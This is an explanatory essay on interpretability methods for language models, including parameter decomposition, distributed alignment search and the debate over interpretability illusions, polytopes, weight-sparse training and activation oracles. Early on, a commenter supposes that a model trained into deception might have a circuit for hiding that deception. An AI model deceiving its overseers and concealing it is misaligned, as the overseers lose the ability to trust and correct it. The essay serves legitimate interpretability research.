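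The computation required could also be a problem. Based on the dimensions the team reports, the network that assigns importance scores has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. The team expects larger models to need larger scoring networks, although the scoring network isn't part of the explanation and the removal tests check its scores. When they announced the work in May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about.

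A commenter on the announcement worried that VPD relies on sparsity. The commenter guessed that the most important circuits are active on a large share of tokens, as a circuit for hiding deception might be once training had made a model deceptive. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are active almost everywhere, as the previous-token pair shows, but would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. The researcher said VPD could in theory separate circuits used on only some tokens, unless the model always used them together, but did not know how well this would work in practice.

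### Mechanisms before features

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey argues that parameter decomposition changes the basic unit of analysis from features, which Olah and colleagues had called the fundamental units of neural networks, to mechanisms, meaning sets of weights that meet the requirements above. Sharkey then defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. On this view, representations result from computations, not the other way round.

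Sharkey thinks decomposing weights could, in theory, resolve several problems with the features-and-circuits framing. A multidimensional feature would be whatever activates a multidimensional mechanism, so the mechanism would determine the feature's boundaries. Features would have a particular geometry because later mechanisms depend on that arrangement. The VPD team has tested little of this so far, since the method's parts are rank-one and the team rarely used the step that groups them into larger mechanisms.

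Adam Shai, whose team had found the fractal of beliefs in a small transformer, doubted that the change was fundamental. He took Sharkey's description of the new approach, replaced "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition", and defined mechanisms as circuits of decomposed activations, and the passage still made sense. Shai also pointed out that when researchers call features fundamental, they often mean only that the model uses them, which is why they test them with interventions.

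Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave within the old one. He agreed that it keeps most of the existing ideas, since he and his colleagues had designed it to fix problems with those ideas. He still thought it was different in important ways, partly because it should reduce confusion about words such as "feature" and "circuit".

Shai is right about how much carries over. VPD still describes a network as a sum of simple parts, few of which matter on any input, and researchers still label those parts from the texts that activate them. But it drops the SAE's assumption that an activation is the sum of its features. In Bushnaq's bear example, a dictionary that listed size, furriness and "bear" with the values that circuits read would count the bear twice. VPD avoids this because only the weights have to add up. A weight matrix can have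 a part for each, reading 0.8, 0.6 and 1 and writing along different directions.

Other readers questioned Sharkey's claim that a decomposition can't be missing any mechanisms if its parts add up to the original weights. One asked what would happen if researchers could explain many small parts but not a large remaining one. That part would contain the missing mechanisms, much as an SAE's reconstruction error contains missing features. Another reader asked about two unrelated mechanisms that both need the full strength of the same weight. Two parts can't each contain the full weight and still add up to the original, so the shared weight would need its own part. If many mechanisms overlapped like this, the decomposition might end up as one part containing the whole model.

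Sharkey also speculates that neuroscience, from which he thinks the field took its framing, has mostly studied activity partly because the strengths of connections between biological neurons are very hard to measure. In artificial networks, researchers can simply look up the weights. Olah and colleagues' 2020 claim about circuits was also about weights. To that extent, parameter decomposition returns to a part of the original proposal that received less attention once researchers concentrated on SAEs.

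## Other methods and the assumptions they drop

Parameter decomposition grew out of dissatisfaction with SAEs, so nobody could have chosen it in 2023. Several other methods are older or developed separately. The case that a method was overlooked is strongest for causal abstraction, the approach Potts works on, because researchers had already applied it to a 7-billion-parameter language model by May 2023.

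### Swapping a sum

SAE researchers collect a list of features, then try to work out what each one does. Researchers using causal abstraction instead start by writing down an algorithm the model might be using, then test whether parts of the model play the roles of the algorithm's variables.

Potts illustrates this with a model that correctly completes "2 * (3 + 5) =" with 16 and "3 * (2 + 1) =" with 9. Suppose researchers think that a certain activation holds the sum in brackets. They run the model on the first problem, called the base, but replace that activation with its value from the second problem, called the source. If they are right, the model should now multiply 2 by 3 and answer 6. If it still answers 16, the activation probably doesn't hold the sum, and if it answers 9, the activation probably holds the final result. The researchers repeat this with many pairs, and the share for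 which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Two groups developed such swaps independently around 2020, but could swap only whole neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, removed that restriction. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), changes the base activation b only along certain directions, using the source activation s:

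b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

The rows of R are perpendicular directions of length one. Rs and Rb measure how far each activation extends along them, and Rᵀ turns the difference back into a change in the activation.

Their toy example is a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the results and answers "true" if the total is above 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) become (−0.34, 0.94), which total 0.60, so the answer is "false". The inputs (1, 1) become (0.60, 1.28), which total 1.88, so the answer is "true". Replacing the first input of (0, 1) with the first input of (1, 1) should therefore change the answer to "true". Copying over the first neuron's value gives (0.60, 0.94), which totals 1.54, so the answer stays "false". But the network stores the first input along the direction (0.94, 0.34), and the value along that direction is 0 for (0, 1) and 1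 for (1, 1). Changing that value from 0 to 1 gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes "true".

DAS finds R by training. For each pair of inputs, the hypothesized algorithm determines what the model should answer after the swap, such as 6 in Potts's example. Training adjusts R so that the model gives those answers as often as possible, without changing the model's weights.

### From toy networks to Alpaca

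DAS still assumes that variables lie along linear directions, but a variable can span as many dimensions as necessary. It uses no dictionary or sparsity penalty, and it doesn't require features to add up to the activation.

Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with DAS on two small tasks. In the first, a network judged whether (w = x) = (y = z), and DAS found where it stored the results of the two inner comparisons. In the second, a language model judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS seemed to find a representation of that relation, but the representation turned out to store the identities of the two words together. So even a perfect score can leave some doubt about what a variable represents.

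Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied an extended version to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, in *Interpretability at Scale*. They told it to say yes only if a price fell between two amounts, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They then tested four algorithms it might be using. Checking the price against the lower limit alone scored 0.90, and checking it against both limits separately scored 0.86. Using the midpoint of the range scored 0.70, and treating the range as a single unit scored 0.72. Random directions would score about 0.5 for the first two algorithms and 0.6 for the other two. The directions for the lower limit also had an accuracy of 0.95 on a price range that the team had not used in training.

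As a control, the team repeated the search on a model with random weights. The best score was 69%, little better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. When they tested those directions on new inputs, the score fell to zero.

### Against sparse autoencoders

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared DAS directly with SAEs in a benchmark, *MIB*. They found that DAS was the best method for locating variables, and that SAE latents were no better than an activation's own coordinates, which they call neurons. The table shows the scores reported by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Each score is the percentage of swaps that gave the predicted answer in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

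| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Carried digit in an addition | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS has an advantage here, as probes did in the detection tests, because it learns new directions for each variable, while training can only choose among the SAE's fixed directions. That advantage doesn't explain why SAE latents failed to beat neurons, since researchers selected both in the same way.

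The last row shows a risk of starting from a hypothesis. If a model computes 17 + 25 by carrying a 1, replacing the carried digit with the 0 from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. No method reliably produced this change in Gemma. The methods may have failed to find the carried digit, or Gemma may not carry digits. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds along two paths that don't resemble the method taught in school.

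DAS can only test variables that researchers have already thought of. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding unknown ones. DAS also needs pairs of inputs whose parts correspond. Potts notes that "(1 + 2) * (3 + 5) =" has two inner sums, so it is unclear which one to swap. Researchers may then choose convenient examples that favour their hypothesis. More than one algorithm can also fit the same network, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows.

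### A direction that shouldn't work

In November 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can also succeed for the wrong reason. They built a network with three hidden units whose output equals its input x. The units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

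Suppose the input is 1 and researchers swap in the value from an input of 5, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces the output for an input of 5 by using the difference in a unit the network ignores to switch on a unit that is normally inactive. This makes the direction look as though it carries the input.

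They found a similar case in GPT-2. The test sentences mention two people, such as Mary and John, then describe John giving something and stop just before the recipient's name. The correct next word is "Mary", and the model tracks which name came first to predict it. They used DAS to find a direction for this in an MLP that earlier work had judged unimportant. Swapping along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although swapping the MLP's entire activation didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

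Two months later, Potts, Geiger and others who had developed DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu et al., 2024). They applied the same removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, and it failed too, with the output falling from 5 to 1.8. They also pointed out that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They count that as finding nothing, so by their measure DAS gave the correct result for that MLP.

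Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure, arguing that models often spread a signal over several parts, so three parts that each halve a preference could together reverse it. They also reported a case where DAS worked. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, a direction for name order changed the answer 74.8% of the time, and 63.1% after the removal test. The reply's figure for the same place was about 70%, so the two sides largely agreed about where DAS works.

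The reply shows that the removal test can reject a good direction, but it doesn't show that every direction DAS finds is one the model normally uses. Potts accepts this. He considers the extra pathway mathematically real, but grants that it may not matter if no input could ever activate it, and compares it to a talent for opera that only impossible circumstances could bring out. Such a pathway may be good enough for someone who wants to control a model, but it would mislead someone who wants to know where the model keeps its information. Geiger joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues as a co-author for the conference version of their paper (2024).

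The problem is related to a more general one, which is that swapping part of an activation usually produces a combination that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), which Potts co-wrote, examines when this is harmful and proposes a version of DAS that reduces it. Steering with SAEs has the same problem.

### Why DAS needs straight lines

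Using curved maps instead of a rotation could help DAS find any variables that models store non-linearly, but the maps need some limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it, which makes the method meaningless.

The proof relies on two of those assumptions, that each activation still identifies the input exactly and that some activation at each layer can produce any given output. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the activation, calculate what the algorithm's variables would be, and output an activation that leads to the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

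Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models, using the task of predicting who receives an object. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With an eight-layer map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every stage of training for the 410-million-parameter model. Linear maps were nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't give a formal reason why it should.

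Testing on new inputs helps, but researchers disagree about how much. The flexible maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names. In a smaller network, however, they scored above 80% on held-out inputs even though its weights were random. Potts usually recommends such tests as the best protection against false discoveries, but thinks they are not enough to overcome this result.

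The dilemma soon arose in a shared task that Arad and colleagues describe. One team added non-linear steps to DAS and raised the average score for locating the variable for a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues call the gains significant, but warn that more controls are needed to show that the method found variables already in the model rather than creating them.

Causal abstraction is an alternative to SAEs, but it still uses linear directions, so it depends on the linear representation hypothesis more than its contrast with SAEs might suggest.

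### Regions instead of directions

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" (2022) questions whether directions are the right units for describing a network. A ReLU network divides activation space into flat-sided regions, called polytopes, according to which neurons are on. The network is exactly linear within each polytope, but the linear function changes at every boundary. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), doubling x from 0.4 to 0.8 leaves its output at 0, while doubling x from 0.8 to 1.6 switches the neuron on. Lengthening a vector can therefore change the kind of effect it has, as well as the strength. This conflicts with the mathematical linearity that Olah considers essential.

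Lee Sharkey and his co-authors reported that some regions had a single meaning where directions had several, and that region boundaries were denser between different meanings. But 512 ReLU neurons have 2⁵¹² possible on-off patterns, about 10¹⁵⁴, so researchers must group regions before they can describe any of them. Many language models also use smooth functions in place of ReLU, which blur the boundaries. The idea lost support partly because its proponents came to prefer another method, and Sharkey was promoting SAEs by the end of the same year.

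*From Directions to Regions* (2026) makes regions more manageable by dividing activations into clusters, each with a centre and a few directions of its own. The method learns these without labels, as an SAE does. It often beat SAEs at steering, and on two tasks from the MIB benchmark it consistently beat other unsupervised methods at locating variables and was often competitive with supervised ones. It still uses linear directions within each cluster but doesn't assume that one set of directions works everywhere.

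### Sparse weights and ordinary neurons

Researchers can train a less tangled model instead of untangling a finished one. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. One circuit closes a string in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. Two neurons detect that a quotation mark is present and whether it is single or double, and an attention head then copies that information to the end of the string. At the same level of performance, circuits in these models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models.

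This approach gives up on explaining models as developers normally train them. The team estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and had trouble keeping larger ones interpretable. The team was also developing ways to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. The units are still neurons and channels, so the method keeps features and circuits but tries to avoid superposition.

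In 2026, Aryaman Arora and colleagues questioned whether researchers need a dictionary to study ordinary models. They traced circuits through the neurons of a standard language model and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether it matched a verb to its subject. In the problem about the capital of the state containing Dallas, small groups of neurons handled separate steps, much as transcoder latents had in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

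Potts suggests this is because many recent models use gated MLPs, in which one set of weights computes each neuron's value and another controls how much of it passes through. SAE designers borrowed this idea for one design, so Potts thinks these MLPs already behave somewhat like SAEs. He presents this as a personal opinion, and it conflicts with tests by Ameisen and colleagues, in which transcoders were much more interpretable than neurons. The results may be compatible, since a small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if each neuron is hard to label.

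### Asking a model to explain

Activation oracles, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues described in December 2025, drop both the dictionary and the sparsity penalty. Researchers insert an activation from one language model into the input of a second model, then ask the second model a question about it in ordinary language. They train the second model on questions with known answers. On all four main tests, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals. The oracles could also recover information that a model had learned in fine-tuning but that did not appear in its input.

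The main risk is that the second model will make up a plausible answer. Language models are good at guessing from a few clues, and a fluent guess looks the same as a reading of the activation. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders have a partial safeguard, because a bad description should make the activation harder to rebuild, but this doesn't prevent every false description. Potts's objection to automatic labels for SAE latents also applies here. A text that lets a second model recover an activation is enough to identify it, but need not describe it faithfully in human terms.

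### What was available in 2023

| Method | Available by late 2023? | Main assumption it drops | Linear directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Yes, on a 7-billion-parameter model | One sparse dictionary covers everything | Yes |
| Polytopes | Yes, as an early proposal | A direction means the same thing everywhere | Within each region |
| Circuits of neurons | In principle | Neurons need untangling | Yes, one per neuron |
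| Weight-sparse training | In principle, at high cost | The model to explain is already trained | Yes, one per neuron or channel |
| Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders | No | Features form a fixed list | Not required |

DAS is the clearest case of a working method that researchers passed over in the rush to SAEs. It had a causal test, a random control and a result on a 7-billion-parameter model five months before Bricken and colleagues published their SAEs for a one-layer model. In February 2024, three months before the Golden Gate demonstration, Huang, Wu and colleagues also showed in *RAVEL* that a version of DAS was the best available method for separating a city's attributes in Llama 2 7B. DAS could not have listed features nobody had thought of, which is what people wanted SAEs to do, but it could have been used to check whether the model used the features SAEs found.

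Neurons are a less certain case. They were available to researchers from the start, but the evidence before 2024 mostly suggested that they were too polysemantic to use. Samuel Marks and colleagues later found that circuits of SAE latents were much smaller than circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues got a different result on the same kind of test, but they used better ways of tracing influence, so the earlier preference for dictionaries was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

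The verbal methods needed language models capable enough to learn to read activations, and early versions appeared only in 2024. They are the only methods in the table that don't rely on linear directions, and their results are the hardest to verify. Sutter and colleagues' proof helps explain why. A more flexible translator can find more in an activation, but more of what it appears to find can also come from the translator itself.
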